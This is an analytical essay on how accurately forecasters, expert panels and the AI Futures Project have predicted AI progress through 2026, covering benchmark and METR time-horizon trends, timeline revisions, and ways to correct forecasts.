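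Todd says he did something similar. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between them, 5.5 months, expects 4.5-fold growth. That is a little over half the true figure if the fast trend holds and almost 40% too high if the slow one returns. Hedging produced forecasts that were too slow because the fast trend continued, but it was not a mistake in itself.

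*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. It described slower progress as plausible because companies were relying on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and the gains from this might shrink if the underlying model stayed the same.

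Some forecasters still expect fast trends to fade. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The project expected growth to slow soon, and its median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year.

Forecasts of a growing quantity are also too low when they start from outdated figures. If a quantity doubles every four months, a figure that is four months old is half the current one. Old figures account for around 40% of the 2025 survey's miss on revenue and up to half of its miss on Cybench.

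But a newer figure does not guarantee a better forecast. On FrontierMath, respondents who had seen o3's score overestimated the result, and on SWE-bench Verified the median forecast was too high even though some people had reasoned from an old score. Careful modellers can also work from old data. Brendan Halstead, who helps build the AI Futures Project's model, wrote in August that some of its inputs had not been updated since December, although he had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure in the meantime.

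### Percentage points and proportional steps

Todd also attributes his slow forecasts to thinking in percentage points. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12% than one from 10% to 20%, which is also a doubling.

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will forecast 12% two years later. Doubling every six months would give 64%, but a score cannot double forever. A better method is to multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same factor each time. The odds about doubled between 2% and 4%, and four more steps of that size bring the score to 42%. That is 30 points above the first forecast, although both use the same past scores.

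The LEAP panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) show signs of this mistake. The best score was about 7%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. In percentage points, the forecasts rise fairly steadily, by seven in the first year and about five in each year after that. But they imply that the odds more than double in the first year and then grow by only about a third each year. Panellists may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but they could also have reached these forecasts by adding a similar number of points each year.

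This mistake explains little of the error in the 2025 survey, however. Three of the four benchmarks scored in percentages started between 24% and 55%, where forecasts in points and in odds differ less. On Cybench, respondents expected 57% of the actual gain measured in points and 52% measured as a proportional change in the odds. On OSWorld, they expected 74% and 73%. The mistake could matter more on FrontierMath, which started at 2%. The early forecasts there were the furthest off, but no smooth trend in points or odds would have predicted o3's jump.

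### Habits from other subjects, and guesses about companies

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, where forecasters do well by checking how often something has happened before and expecting little change. This could explain why they expected less AI progress than AI experts did in the XPT. The habit helped them on other topics, since *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

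A habit learned from forecasting geopolitics is a weaker explanation for the errors since the XPT. By the LEAP panel's eighth wave, superforecasters expected at least as much growth in METR's time horizon as the experts did. Either superforecasters have changed how they approach AI, or the panel's superforecasters differ from those in the XPT. The experts also underestimated growth, and a habit from geopolitics is unlikely to be the reason.

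Forecasters also have to guess what AI companies will train their models to do and which results they will publish. Many survey respondents wrongly expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores. Epoch AI's analyst thought the same expectation might explain a small part of respondents' error on biological and chemical weapons. It cannot explain the whole error, because companies would have the same motive to play down other dangers, and respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy.

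Guesses about training can also make forecasts too high. For example, respondents correctly expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified, but their median forecast overshot the result. Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could conclude that there was one jump in 2026 and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, while Anthropic's unreleased models show that progress has sped up.

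Todd's worst forecast had a different cause. He thought AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original ideas. He had no trend to extrapolate for original ideas, so he had to judge how closely progress there would follow progress on problems with known answers.

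### Have forecasters learned?

Between its first wave, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in spring 2026, the LEAP panel raised its estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely match electricity in importance rose from 38% to 53%. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from credit cards to electricity.

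But most individuals changed little. On the ten-level scale, about 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down. Nobody can check an estimate for 2040 yet, so these changes show that opinion has moved, but not whether it has become more accurate. The panel's near-term forecasts are better evidence, and they suggest the panel has learned less than the revisions imply. Before the survey for the same wave closed, a model had already come within half an hour of the experts' end-of-year forecast for METR's time horizon.

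In March 2025 Todd published an essay on whether AI would match people at most tasks by 2030, with figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but he now counts about three of those figures as on track and three or four as too slow. He says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped taking a midpoint between trends and started thinking in proportional steps, and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. His forecast of six hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 does look better than the panel's, but it is only one forecast, and it had the advantage of starting from a recent figure.

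Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reported in February 2026 that their expected dates had moved later during 2025, but they have moved them earlier ever since. The table shows the median dates that two of them give for two milestones. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

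| When they gave the date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came partly from new data. The AI Futures Project had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After new models kept to the fast trend, it cut this to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A commenter under the project's post noted that the new dates lay between its original ones and those of late 2025.

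The November change was larger, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put that speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

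In August, the authors had seemed more confident. They used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned toward confirming their existing views. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would have been.

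Lifland had also set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown errors. He had done this before, putting an earlier coding milestone in 2030 when the previous model gave December 2028, and in August he thought his own date looked more accurate. If the November forecast is right, the model's date was better. Unknown errors can make a forecast too slow as easily as too fast, so they are a reason to widen the range of dates, but moving the middle of the range needs a separate reason.

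The authors may have overreacted, because METR's figure is an estimate and the November dates have not arrived. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks many people were making up for earlier failures to update, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months. He also worries that some are now going too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

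Expected dates for AGI had already swung in both directions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that they moved earlier around the release of the first reasoning models, were pushed back during 2025, and moved earlier again at the start of 2026. It argues that AI became steadily more useful every month throughout these swings. The FrontierMath forecasts overshot in a similar way after the o3 announcement. People who react to surprises this way are learning something, but their forecasts may not become more accurate.

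### Three ways to correct a forecast

One way to correct a forecast is to shift it by the average past error. In the first results of Steinhardt's Hypermind contest, scores beat the forecasts by 11.6 points on average, so at the end of 2024 someone could have added 11.6 points to each median in the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Shifted forecast | New error |
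|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 99.6% | 18.7 too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 too low | 73.6% | 8.4 too low |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 71.6% | 1.0 too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 51.6% | 10.9 too high |
| Average size of error | | | 10.1 | | 9.8 |

The shift improves two forecasts, worsens the other two and leaves the average error almost unchanged. Any shift between 0.7 and 12.6 points gives the same average error, and every other shift gives a larger one. Flawed tests probably held down the score on SWE-bench Verified. If that benchmark is excluded, the shift reduces the average error on the other three from 11.1 to 6.8 points, although it still makes the FrontierMath forecast much worse.

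Applying the same correction to every forecast does more harm when the forecasts cover several subjects. The three companies' revenue was nearly double the survey's forecast. If forecasters had corrected for this by doubling all their forecasts, they would have expected 4% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, but about 0.6% did. Their RE-Bench forecast would have been 2.2, well above the highest average score possible on the seven tasks.

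The AI Futures Project refines this rule by stretching a scenario's remaining schedule according to how fast events have followed it so far. In February 2026, it calculated that if events kept to 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the project expected AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027. The rule assumes a constant pace, so it can't predict when progress will speed up.

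Trend extrapolation is a better default for benchmarks and METR's time horizon. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI capabilities earned them largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction. In the XPT, trend extrapolation did at least as well as the median participant.

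The main difficulty is choosing which trend to extend. Extending METR's time horizon from April 2026 to the end of the year at the slower pace gives the median expert's forecast, and extending it at the faster pace gives roughly Todd's. Telling the panel to extrapolate might therefore not have changed its answer. The November update from Lifland and colleagues extends several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The resulting dates range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

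Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to extrapolation itself. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations or *AI 2027* implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He makes little use of data from Anthropic, the source of METR's evidence of acceleration, because it has published less detail. If Naam and METR are both right, extrapolation can still predict benchmark results well, but forecasters should not use the same trend line to predict how much work AI will do.

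The third option is to give more weight to forecasters with good records on AI questions. Metaculus already weights forecasters by their records on all subjects, and its weighted forecast had mixed results on AI questions.

Forecasters' track records on AI alone are short and partly reflect luck and timing. For example, people who answered the 2025 survey after the o3 announcement had an advantage. Sorting forecasters by when they expect human-level machines doesn't help either, because it made no clear difference to scores in that survey. Cotra came third, but her next forecast of METR's time horizon was still too low.

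A forecaster's accuracy in one subject may also be a poor guide to their accuracy in another. Nardo checked an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, claim by claim. Its technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then act as agents. Most of its forecasts about politics and culture did not. Nardo's judgment is informal, but it suggests that scorers should rate forecasters separately on each subject. The 2025 survey had five questions on benchmarks, one on revenue and one on public concern, so it could support a weak ranking of forecasters on benchmarks and almost none on revenue or public concern.
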